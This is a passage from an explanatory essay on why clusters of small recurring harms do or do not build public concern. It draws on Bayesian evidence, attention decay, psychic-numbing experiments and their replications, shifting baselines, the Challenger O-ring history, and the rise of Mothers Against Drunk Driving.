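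The case supports the weak claim and counts against the strong one. A hijacking, a bombing, a mysterious crash and two commissions had produced a set of proposals, but many were adopted only after a catastrophe. It is harder to say how much the earlier proposals mattered. Birkland found that some of the ideas about cockpit security were new, so a large enough shock can also prompt people to think of new remedies.

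Ready-made proposals may also suit the last disaster better than the present one, so accumulated lessons can help a government act faster without helping it choose better. Many of the proposals made after Pan Am 103 and TWA 800 concerned bombs, whereas the September 11 hijackers used knives and similar weapons. After some 40 years of aviation security measures, the Homeland Security and Defense Center at the research organisation RAND complained that reviews following a catastrophe usually add new measures without reexamining the strategy.

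### An illustration: evidence from ten incidents

Many weak pieces of evidence can together outweigh a strong one. Suppose engineers think the odds that a product has a systemic fault are 1 to 1,000. Then an incident occurs that is twice as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the odds double to 2 to 1,000. Ten independent incidents of this kind double the original odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1,000, which makes the fault about as likely as not.

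Suppose instead that there is only one incident, but a striking one that is 50 times as likely if the fault exists. The odds rise to 50 to 1,000, a probability of about 5 percent. The ten dull incidents together are much stronger evidence, since they raise the probability to about 51 percent. If the striking incident comes after them, the probability rises to about 98 percent.

This calculation depends on the incidents being independent. Ten news reports that all copy one original double the odds only once. If the ten incidents amount to only five independent ones, they multiply the odds by 32, less than the striking event does. If the first incident doubles the odds but each of the others, being partly a repeat, multiplies them by only 1.2, the total is about 10. A shared cause can also weaken the evidence. If a heatwave would have made ten machines fail with or without the fault, those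 failures are no evidence of the fault.

Counting only the failures can also mislead. If millions of machines are in use, ten might fail by chance, and the machines that worked are evidence too. The calculation assumes that whoever judged that each incident doubles the odds has already allowed for this.

Someone also has to collect the incidents, as investigators of vehicle defects do. If ten owners each know only about their own breakdown, each can justify odds of only 2 to 1,000 that there is a defect. People may also give a striking event more weight as evidence than it deserves. In a theoretical model of climate politics, Galanis and colleagues (2026) assume that voters do this with vivid floods and wildfires. In the same model, a disaster can raise public belief in a danger without a matching change in policy, partly because recovery also needs money and attention.

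### An illustration: attention that fades

Unlike evidence, attention decays. Suppose each small incident produces a spike of 100 units of attention, such as news stories per day, and that attention halves every week. If an incident occurs every ten weeks, average attention is about 14. (Each spike adds up to 100 ÷ ln 2, or about 144 unit-weeks, which is divided by the ten weeks between incidents.) A disaster that produces a single spike of 1,000 gets ten times as much attention at first, but after ten weeks that has halved ten times, to just below 1.

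That comparison slightly favors the small incidents. The single disaster still gets more total attention for about the first 100 weeks. By then the series has had ten spikes of 100 and has caught up, but it pulls ahead only if the incidents continue.

The average of 14 also includes long quiet spells. Attention to each small incident falls below 1 in just under seven weeks and is down to about 0.1 when the next one arrives. So little carries over that attention alone would not build the kind of pressure in Jones and Baumgartner's simulation. If politicians respond only when attention passes 300, they will respond to the disaster but never to the small incidents, however long those continue. Repeated incidents can still give campaigners regular chances to speak, but something more durable than news coverage has to accumulate between incidents, such as evidence, a prepared proposal or an organisation.

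The example assumes that each new incident gets as much attention as the last. A reporter who has spotted a pattern may give the next incident more, but people who have grown numb or used to such incidents may give it less. A modest decline is enough to reverse the result. If each incident gets 10 percent less attention than the one before, the series never overtakes the single disaster in total attention, however long it runs. If each gets 20 percent less, the series never gets more than half as much attention as the disaster.

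## The case that many small harms numb people

Whether a long series of incidents can hold people's concern depends on how they respond to the tenth or the hundredth. Slovic and several other psychologists expect a weak response because they think feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. They call this psychic numbing. *If I Look At The Mass*, Slovic's essay on genocide, describes caring people who would make a great effort to rescue one person but become indifferent when that person is one of many.

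The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" in 1967 for something more extreme. Survivors of Hiroshima said they very quickly stopped feeling, which helped them cope. Most of the later research looks at people who are in no danger and who read about the victims on paper.

Ten incidents can be much better evidence of a hidden fault than one. But if these psychologists are right, by the time somebody has collected hundreds, the number may no longer worry anyone.

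### Saving the same lives in a larger crisis

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is large relative to the original stimulus. A candle noticeably brightens a dark room but not a sunlit one. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested whether people judge saving lives the same way in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996).

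Researchers asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials in a small developing country, choosing between government programmes. Two of the programmes would provide clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme separately with a transport programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to 6. The small camp's programme averaged 0.45 and the large camp's −0.20. When the researchers then asked about the two camps directly, 44 percent of the students said it was better to save lives in the smaller one, although nearly all of them had just confirmed that the number saved was the same.

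A second experiment, with 162 students, used a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive. This would meet another 45 percent of the need in the small camps and another 2 percent in the large ones. Students chose to send the plane 93 percent of the time when the camps were small and 59 percent when they were large. They did not mark the plane down most in large camps that had hardly any water. They should have done so if they had the sensible worry that a little water in a huge, desperate camp might start a riot or fail to stop reinfection.

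In the last experiment, 165 students stated how many lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required it to save more lives if the disease killed more people. The median answer in this group was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year and 100,000 for one with 290,000. By those medians, a treatment that saved 10,000 people a year would deserve the money for the first disease but not for the second.

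The effect depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When the same students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, only about 16 percent ranked them by the proportion of patients saved. People can evidently count lives consistently when the comparison is easy to make.

These experiments gave everyone the size of the camp, so they did not test which total people would choose as a comparison. Ten deaths from a faulty part may look like a lot among the owners of one model of car and like nothing among all road deaths, so how much such a cluster matters to people may depend on which total they use.

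### One child and many children

In 1987 a small child fell down a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000. People tend to give more to a particular person than to an anonymous group or a statistic, which psychologists call the identified-victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) studied this effect by paying people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then handing them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others gave figures on food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa.

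In the first study, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Those who hadn't read it gave an average of $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the figures. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by reducing the average donation for Rokia to $1.36. Donations in response to the figures hardly changed.

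A later study, with 159 participants, is more relevant to clusters. Participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading Rokia's story alone, $1.14 after reading the figures alone, and $1.43 after reading a letter that contained both. This suggests that a journalist who adds the death toll to a story about the latest victim may weaken it. But the figures in the letter were in the millions, and a reader might react quite differently to news of a twelfth death from the same product.

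A named girl differs from a set of figures in two ways, because she is both identifiable and alone. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) separated these factors by naming and picturing every child and changing only the number. They paid 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each for a survey and invited them to donate some of it. The average gift was 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two. In another experiment, 107 students responded to one, two and eight children in turn, and their average donations were 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor. Facial sensors also recorded the most activity in the muscle used for smiling, which the researchers took as a sign of positive feeling, when students responded to a single child.

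These differences are small, and the one between 24.5 and 21.5 kronor is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Even so, the pattern is stranger than what Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes compassion that levels off as the number of victims grows from compassion that falls. In the Swedish experiments it fell, and eight children received less money in total than one child did.

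Västfjäll and colleagues also found a way to prevent the fall. They asked 131 students how much they would hypothetically give. The average answer was 31.8 kronor for one child and 20.0 for eight unrelated children, but 32.1 for eight children whom the researchers described as a family and showed in one photograph. People may find it easier to care about a group they see as a single unit than about a number. Lawyers and campaigners often present the buyers of a defective product as such a group, but we can only guess whether people would see them that way.

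The same researchers also tested a scenario about deaths rather than donations, asking 559 students in Oregon to choose between two plans for dealing with a train that was leaking toxic chemicals. The first plan had equal chances of 60 or 40 deaths. The second had equal chances of 150 deaths or none, and about half the students chose it. When the second plan's better outcome was the death of one named engineer instead of no deaths, only 34 percent chose it. With three named engineers, 40 percent did, a rise that could easily be due to chance. The students clearly responded to the first named death, but there is little sign that further deaths made them care less.

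### What happened when others repeated the studies

In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) tried to replicate Small and colleagues' work on the identified-victim effect and found no support for the effect. In Small and colleagues' first study, having an identifiable victim explained roughly 6 percent of the variation in donations. The replication's estimate was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval that reached only 0.3 percent, according to the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's public database of replications.

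Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found in an experiment that identifying victims increased donations only when there was a single victim. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered online replication with 2,003 Americans. People were no more willing to contribute to one identified victim than to one unidentified victim. FORRT's entry on *The "identified victim" effect* lists the replication as failed.

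These results do not prove that nobody gives more to a named child, because people may respond differently to an online request than to one that arrives with five one-dollar bills in an envelope. But the original studies had between 99 and 165 participants, so the newer evidence deserves more weight. It also undermines the finding that statistics dampen sympathy, because that finding depends on a named child attracting extra money in the first place.

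The replications do not undermine the refugee-camp experiments, because those experiments did not identify individual victims. Numbing, defined as diminishing sensitivity to numbers, is therefore better supported than the claim that one identified victim arouses more concern than many people do.

### What the curve implies for a cluster

Psychologists usually describe diminishing sensitivity with a value function from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and each extra unit counts for less than the one before. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) argues that when people apply such a function to lives, they vigorously protect a person who is the only one at risk but value the same person less in a larger tragedy.

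A simple version for deaths is

v(N) = N^a

where N is the number of deaths, v is how bad they seem, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a were exactly 1, twice as many deaths would seem twice as bad. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the death tolls of wars and the best estimate of a was 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as bad.

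If a = 0.5, v is the square root of the number of deaths, so one accident that kills 100 people scores 10. Now suppose 100 accidents kill one person each. If people react to each death as if it were the first, every accident scores 1 and the total is 100, ten times the score of the single disaster. If they respond to the running total of deaths, the combined score is the square root of 100, which is also 10.

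People might also restart their count from time to time. Suppose ten people die each year for ten years, and the public responds to each year's total. Its response to each year is then the square root of 10, about 3.2, and its responses over the decade add up to about 32.

Whichever way people count, the hundred small accidents score at least as much as the disaster, so the curve alone does not show that people neglect clusters. It does predict that people who follow the running total will be indifferent to the latest incident. The first death adds 1 to the score, but the hundredth raises it only from 9.95 to 10. A campaigner who hopes that the next death will change people's minds would be disappointed, even if the public already regarded the total as a disaster.

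Psychologists need a further assumption to explain why people might neglect a whole cluster of incidents. For example, most people may never hear about most of them. Or, as Västfjäll and colleagues propose, concern may start to fall at some point as the total grows, so that a running total of a hundred moves people less than a total of ten. This is a hypothesis, and their donation experiments included no more than eight children.

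The experiment on wars gives some reason to think that accumulated harm builds more concern than a single disaster, provided that people meet the harm in small pieces and keep responding to each one. When the researchers presented the same losses as deaths per day instead of per war, the estimate of *a* rose from 0.32 to 0.99, meaning that people's judgments became almost proportional to the number of deaths.

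Risk analysts had already used the same formula to estimate what accidents cost society, often with the exponent a above 1 because they believed one large accident was worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. With a = 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people scores 1,000, while 100 single deaths counted separately score 100. Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no function of the number of deaths could predict an accident's impact on society, because so much depends on its signal value, or what it seems to reveal about future danger. They wanted analysts to work out in detail which events were likely to follow an accident.

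Their objection applies just as well when a is below 1. Slovic's later work is consistent with it as long as the curve describes how much people value lives. Anyone who uses the curve to forecast public concern about a danger makes the mistake he warned against in 1984.

### Fear of large accidents

As the number of deaths rises, fear for oneself may change differently from sympathy for strangers. Slovic's surveys had found that people dread hazards that could kill many at once, and Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, measured how this fear changes with the number of deaths. They told each of 83 students in Granada, Spain, that an unknown disease would kill either 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. On a scale from 0 to 10, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, and almost the same for 1,000 as for 100.

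Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found the same pattern with an earthquake and a factory accident, though those two experiments had only 30 participants each. Participants in another experiment said that losing 1,000 euros would upset them more than losing 100, so the pattern was not due to a failure to tell the numbers apart. In two further experiments, they asked participants how many deaths would cause the greatest fear, and the median answer was 100 in both. In one of these, they also asked about social circles, and the median circle had 77 people. They suggest that people are most sensitive to events that could wipe out everyone they know, perhaps because losing one's group was once a threat to survival. Within that experiment, however, people with larger circles had only a weak tendency to name larger numbers.

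Distance also mattered. Ninety students in Berlin rated their fear of a disease in Germany and of the same disease in Egypt. The familiar pattern appeared for Germany, but fear of the disease in Egypt was low regardless of the number of deaths. The refugee-camp and donation experiments all concerned distant strangers, so they may underestimate how strongly people respond to a danger that could reach them.

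None of these experiments compared a hundred deaths at once with a hundred deaths over ten years. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) made that kind of comparison in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, but in a computer simulation. They relied on earlier research for the finding that people react more strongly to the single event, and asked whether that reaction might be reasonable. In one version, an event killed a fifth of an age group in a population like that of the United States, either immediately or over ten years. The sudden event led to more lost years of life over the following century, especially if it killed children or young adults, who would have had children of their own.

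Part of this result follows from the setup. The sudden deaths all came at the start, while the gradual ones continued for a decade, so the victims of the gradual harm lived several years longer on average. Much of the difference would presumably disappear if the sudden event struck halfway through the decade. The simulation may give people a reason to fear a catastrophe more than a slow harm, but it does not measure whether they do, or for how long.

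The shape of the curve may also depend on the death tolls people are used to. The psychologist Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, argues that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Most fatal events kill very few people, so people notice differences between small tolls more than differences between large ones. If he is right, people in a country with few mass deaths should find a medium-sized disaster especially shocking. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero describe some supporting evidence that, in problems with lives at stake, participants in the United States and Japan, who rarely experience very large death tolls, were more willing to gamble than those in India and Indonesia. On this account, numbing is partly learned and could change as the news changes.

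### From one sitting to several years

The main weakness of the case for numbing is that most of its experiments measure what people give, or say they would give, in a few minutes. They don't measure people's attention, opinions or priorities, let alone whether laws change. People who give nothing may still want the government to act, and generous donors may never think about the subject again.

Västfjäll and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Donors gave more than $4 billion after Hurricane Katrina, which seems inconsistent with numbness. They note that such disasters receive massive coverage, including victims' personal stories, and last long enough for people to think about what has happened, while their own participants had only a moment to decide. They add that the Katrina donations were tiny compared with the more than $250 billion in damage, and they expect numbness to return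 once the emergency fades.

Thinking may not restore people's missing sympathy, but it can lead them to act without it. In *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (2013), Slovic, Zionts and colleagues conclude that governments cannot depend on feelings to stop mass killing and should commit to legal and institutional responses in advance. A regulator that must investigate after a fixed number of complaints works on the same principle, because its staff must act whether or not their concern grows with each complaint.

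Most of the experiments also presented the victims all at once, as when the students read that a camp held 250,000 people. Västfjäll and colleagues came closest to testing repetition when they showed the same students successive blocks of appeals. Donations and positive feelings were higher for the earlier appeals, whatever the number of children in them. Repetition could have dulled the students' feelings, but they could also have been tired of the task, and the whole experiment took place in one session. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years and measure their concern after each new incident.

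## How recurring harms come to seem normal

People can stop reacting to a repeated harm without losing sympathy for its victims. Suppose about forty people die on a county's roads every year. A resident may grieve over each death and still regard forty as an ordinary number that nobody needs to explain. The resident's standard of comparison has changed, which is different from the weakness of feeling called psychic numbing. In Kingdon's account, people come to see a condition as a problem partly by comparing it with something better. If they compare each year only with the one before, they will notice nothing wrong when a harm recurs at a steady rate.

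### Shrinking fish

In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists uses the fish stocks at the start of its members' careers as the baseline for measuring later losses. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and accepts those as normal. If stocks halve during each of three successive careers, every generation reports a loss of 50 percent, but only an eighth of the original fish remain.

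In *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, a talk in New Zealand, Pauly (2016) showed photographs of anglers with their catch at Key West, Florida, in 1956, in the 1980s and in 2007. The fish get smaller, but in his caption for the 1980s Pauly calls the anglers "still happy and proud". In the Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although older people in the same area could remember when they were.

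### How soon people stop mentioning the weather

People's sense of what is normal can shift much faster than one generation replaces another. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated the speed of this shift from how often Americans mentioned the weather on Twitter. They collected 2.18 billion posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of weather words to identify those about the weather. The more of these posts people in a county sent in a week, the more remarkable the researchers took that week's weather to be.

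For each county, the researchers compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same time of year. Some counties had since warmed or cooled more than others, and in different seasons, so the researchers could test whether a given departure from the old average drew fewer comments in places that had already had several years of it. They controlled for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

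In cold weather, a week 3°C colder than the old average drew extra comment at first, but not after more than five such years in a row. People seemed to base their sense of normal on temperatures from two to eight years earlier, especially those from two to four years earlier. Hot, humid weather became unremarkable even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped mentioning the temperature because they had adapted to it, perhaps by buying air conditioners or warmer coats. They measured the mood of posts that contained no weather words and found that extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on something that still made them unhappy. This is almost the reverse of numbing, although the feeling was people's own discomfort, not sympathy for others.

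A made-up example shows how much such a short memory could hide. Suppose a type of accident kills 1,000 people in one year, and the toll rises by 50 every year after that. After twenty years, it has doubled to 2,000. But someone whose baseline is the average toll from two to eight years earlier, which is 1,750, sees a rise of only 14 percent. If the toll then stays at 2,000, it will look entirely normal eight years later. Nobody has shown that people forget death tolls on the same schedule as temperatures, and a death is surely more memorable than a cold week.

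Twitter posts also measure only attention, and a person can worry about climate change without mentioning a warm week. Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was higher in counties where temperatures had risen above the moving baseline, but they treat this as an initial result. They studied only average temperatures and suggest that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. Mass shootings and fatal crashes are more like floods than mild winters, so it would be rash to assume that people get used to such incidents within five years.

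### The Challenger O-rings

Experts can come to accept a danger even while they keep detailed records of it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

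According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the joints. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", but managers left it largely unchanged. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a backup seal, while acknowledging in the same document that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure reached about 40 percent of its expected maximum.

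In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Inspectors found no worse damage to a primary ring in that type of joint on any recovered booster. Nobody reported the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, but it kept flying the shuttle. As damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable.

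In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how careful engineers came to accept recurring damage to the boosters. The flight after one with damage often had less damage or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. Some damage was worse than they had come to expect, but it happened in circumstances so unusual that they thought it unlikely to happen again. Eventually damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted, and each safe return made the last decision to fly a precedent for the next.

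The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who approved the *Challenger* launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings, and would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. Vaughan instead writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem, and that the important question is how they defined the risk. Her account better explains the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for years before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*, and NASA had come to regard the foam loss as acceptable too.

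The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* adopted Vaughan's explanation, but the board's agreement is not independent support. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan worked on the board's staff and wrote most of the report's chapter comparing the two accidents.

Normalisation among the public works differently from normalisation at NASA. NASA's engineers debated the damage in formal reviews and recorded their decisions, so investigators could later trace how the standard had moved. The public holds no such reviews, and many people never knew what earlier years were like. The public also gets used to the harm itself, whereas NASA had grown used to a warning sign, because the damaged O-rings hurt nobody before 1986. NASA's decisions shocked outsiders who learned of them, but when a whole country has grown used to a harm, there are few outsiders to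 object. The two processes can also combine. If a regulator's staff come to treat complaints about a product as routine, the public may never hear that the complaints form a cluster.

### Interrupting the process

A disaster can end normalisation, at least for a while. After the loss of *Challenger*, NASA re-examined its list of critical parts, began to record every anomaly and hired more safety staff. It later reduced those staff again under pressure from budget cuts, and a run of successful flights revived the belief that the shuttle was safe to operate routinely.

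Expectations can also return to an earlier level without a disaster. In Moore and colleagues' data, people in counties that had recently cooled were more likely than others to comment on warm weather. If other harms work the same way, a harm that stops for several years should attract attention when it returns.

Another approach is to change how people see a slow trend. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 participants about a fictional town with cold winters and gave each one a graph covering 1939 to 2019. Half the graphs showed the average winter temperature, and the others showed only whether the local lake had frozen. The researchers made the trends equally strong in both kinds of graph. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants who saw a lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, against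 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), puts the difference at a modest 0.40 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference, 7.76 against 6.71, using records from five real lakes that they chose for their strong trends.

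The researchers think the main reason is that people see a sudden break in yes-or-no data. In another experiment, with 398 participants, 73 percent of those who saw a graph of whether a lake froze each winter reported a point at which the pattern changed, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. Neither graph had such a point, because the researchers had generated all the data with a constant rate of change. People who reported a break also tended to rate the effect of climate change higher. A statistical model designed to detect breaks tended to make the same error. A slow rise in temperature can look like ordinary variation from year to year, but a lake that used to freeze most winters and now seldom does seems to have changed suddenly.

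Emotion may explain some of the gap, since people may mind losing ice skating more than a higher average temperature. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels "froze" and "did not freeze" with temperatures above or below 29°F. The wording mattered when the trend was unclear but made little difference when it was obvious.

These experiments show how to present a slow harm to people who have not been living through it. Participants saw eighty years in about two minutes, so they could see the early decades that residents would have forgotten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would also get used to a lake that no longer freezes. Part of the effect also comes from perceiving a sudden shift that never happened, so a campaigner who relied on it would mislead people about the timing of the change, though not its direction.

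### When a harm becomes rarer

Standards can also become stricter as a harm declines. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Other students did the same even after the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who did best.

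Levari and colleagues then tested more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, students saw more of the neutral faces as threatening. When clearly unethical research proposals became rare, students acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

If people judge social problems in this way, they may still think a harm is common after it has greatly declined, because they now count milder cases. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work on a problem may fail to notice their own success. Lasting concern therefore does not prove that the harm has persisted, and a regulator whose rules have worked may get little credit.

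A moving standard isn't always a mistake. Daniel Gilbert, one of the psychologists, gives the example of an emergency room in a quote published by Big Think. When the room is full of gunshot victims, a doctor will tell a patient with a broken arm to wait. On a quiet night, the doctor would treat the same arm promptly. A society that has ended the worst abuses may likewise be right to turn to lesser ones, as long as people don't mistake the wider definition of abuse for a lack of progress.

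The reverse experiment is more relevant to growing harms. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6 percent to 50 percent, students became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. By analogy, an incident that once would have seemed alarming might no longer seem so when worse incidents are common. But this result comes from 22 students looking at dots in a single session, so it is weak evidence about how a public behaves over years.

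Rarity can also narrow a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in many experiments, mostly on visual search, people looking for something that seldom appears become more reluctant to say they have found it, and they miss it more often. An inspector who rarely finds a dangerous defect may therefore overlook the next one, while a campaigner against the same defect starts to see it in more and more cases.

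### What keeps a recurring harm noticeable

Liu and colleagues recommend defining a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions instead of warning people that things are slowly getting worse. A threshold helps only if the people it constrains cannot move it. NASA's original standard did not allow hot gas to reach the O-rings, but the organisations that had to meet the standard could also relax it. A government can also set a threshold too late. The Solutions Journal describes laws that require fish populations to recover to their level of, say, twenty years earlier, when the fish were already depleted.

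People who remember an earlier state have a fixed point of comparison, but someone has to preserve the evidence. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly complains that many fisheries scientists dismiss information about the past as anecdote. Old photographs and catch records can help, and so can a public count that uses the same definition for decades. But a bad record can do harm. Pauly's slides show that inflated figures from China hid a decline in the world's catch that had been under way since the late 1980s.

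People with no memory of anything better can still compare their situation with other countries. If a country with similar roads and traffic has half as many deaths, forty deaths a year in one county no longer seem inevitable. This comparison fails when people attribute the difference to the place itself. According to The Solutions Journal, Americans may know that Alaska has large numbers of big animals without knowing that such numbers were once common farther south. They see the animals as a feature of Alaska and do not miss them at home.

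## The case that organisers and institutions matter more than the pattern of events

Old records and foreign comparisons affect public concern only when people use them. Some sociologists and political scientists conclude that concern depends less on the pattern of events than on the people who interpret it. In their view, after either a disaster or a cluster of incidents, somebody has to name the problem, say who is responsible, propose a remedy and keep raising the issue after reporters have moved on.

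*Social Problems* (1973), a paper by the sociologists Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse, defines a social problem by the complaints and demands people make about a condition, regardless of how bad the condition is. The definition is useful even to researchers who don't accept it, because they can measure the harm and the complaints separately and check whether they rise together.

### Competition among problems

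The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) asked in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* why only some complaints receive public attention, which they treat as scarce. They call newspapers, television, courts and legislatures "public arenas", each with a limited carrying capacity. A front page has room for a few stories, and a committee has time for a few hearings. A more dramatic problem can therefore displace one that is doing as much harm as ever.

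Attention in one arena can also increase attention in another. A newspaper series may prompt a hearing, which gives the newspapers another story, so attention to a problem can grow quickly. It stops growing when the arenas run out of space, competing problems crowd it out, or the drama wears off. The people promoting the problem may then redefine it to make it seem new again.

In *Celebrity status*, Hudson quotes a summary of the model by Geels and Penna, which ranks problems by the attention they get. A few become celebrities, and most stay on the margins. Others get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep attention on them. Lasting concern probably depends most on these groups, since hardly any problem stays famous for long.

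The internet has loosened the limits but not removed them. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, a study of blogs, found that they offered more room and gave outsiders a better chance to speak. But few blogs became recognised places to raise a problem, and bloggers still had to compete for mainstream press coverage.

### Policy entrepreneurs and policy communities

In government, Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do much of the promotion. They put time, money and reputation into a proposal long before it has a chance of passing. Kingdon thought the successful ones had some claim to a hearing, such as expertise or a large membership, and were well connected or good at negotiating. Above all, he thought they were persistent, because nobody knows when a policy window will open.

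Kingdon gave the news media only a small part in this process, partly because the officials he interviewed said they already had more information than they could use. Wolfe and colleagues think he overlooked how coverage helps officials judge which information to take seriously. *The Kingdon-Khan Model* (Khan, Smith and Meyer, 2025) revises his account to include the media, public opinion and social movements.

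Entrepreneurs depend on a wider policy community of specialists and campaigners. Birkland writes that an event gives advocates material for more effective arguments. That material is of little use without advocates. An organised community can supply witnesses, a diagnosis and a draft law while legislators are still paying attention. Earthquake engineers did this, but the smaller community concerned with hurricanes seldom could. Opponents can use the same weeks to play the event down, and Birkland found that groups often try either to expand an issue after an event or to contain it.

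In Birkland's cases, organisation changed the effect of an event, but every case included an event, so they don't show that organisers matter more than events. Showing that would require a case in which concern grew without any unusual event. Drunk driving in the United States comes close.

### Drunk driving before 1980

In a 1968 government report, the physician William Haddon and a colleague estimated that alcohol was involved in 800,000 crashes and 25,000 deaths a year. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, according to the historian Barron Lerner in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* (2019). The deaths were familiar and scattered, a few in each town. Drivers who killed someone often pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour or a traffic violation. Police and prosecutors called the deaths accidents and said the victims were "in the wrong place at the wrong time".

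During the 1970s, federal work on drunk-driving enforcement and treatment helped states to improve their laws, and arrests rose towards the end of the decade. There was no sign that alcohol-related crashes fell as a result. Drunk driving had experts, an official estimate of the deaths and some government programmes, but the public showed little concern.

### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

The first well-known group of campaigners came from outside the field. In 1978 Doris Aiken, a journalist in upstate New York, founded Remove Intoxicated Drivers after a very drunk driver killed two local teenagers. Two years later in California, a hit-and-run driver with several drunk-driving convictions killed Candy Lightner's 13-year-old daughter. Appalled by how leniently the courts treated such drivers, Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers (later renamed Mothers Against Drunk Driving, or MADD)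 within months.

The Communication Initiative's *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem* summarises a 1988 article by the sociologist Craig Reinarman on the rise of Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). It describes how the founder, Candy Lightner, began by asking for a state task force, which politicians could safely support because nobody opposed it. MADD then hired a direct-mail firm to raise money, starting with a list of Christian households. Local chapters supported bereaved families and watched in court how judges handled drunk drivers. By 1985, Lerner reports, MADD had more than 300 chapters and 600,000 volunteers.

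MADD called itself the "Voice of the Victim" and told the public about victims one at a time. Bereaved parents were hard to argue with, and their stories suited television. A named victim also gives a reporter someone to interview and a legislator someone to face. These advantages don't depend on whether a named victim reliably arouses more sympathy than a statistic, which replications of the donation experiments give reason to doubt.

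The stories also turned what police had called an accident into a crime, and the driver into a "violent killer". Low's (2004) dissertation on newspaper coverage found that reporting on drunk driving increased significantly between 1981 and 1990, and that reporters came, to some extent, to portray the drunk driver as more deviant. Reporters told Low that MADD's story was very attractive to journalists, but they adopted the group's language only in part.

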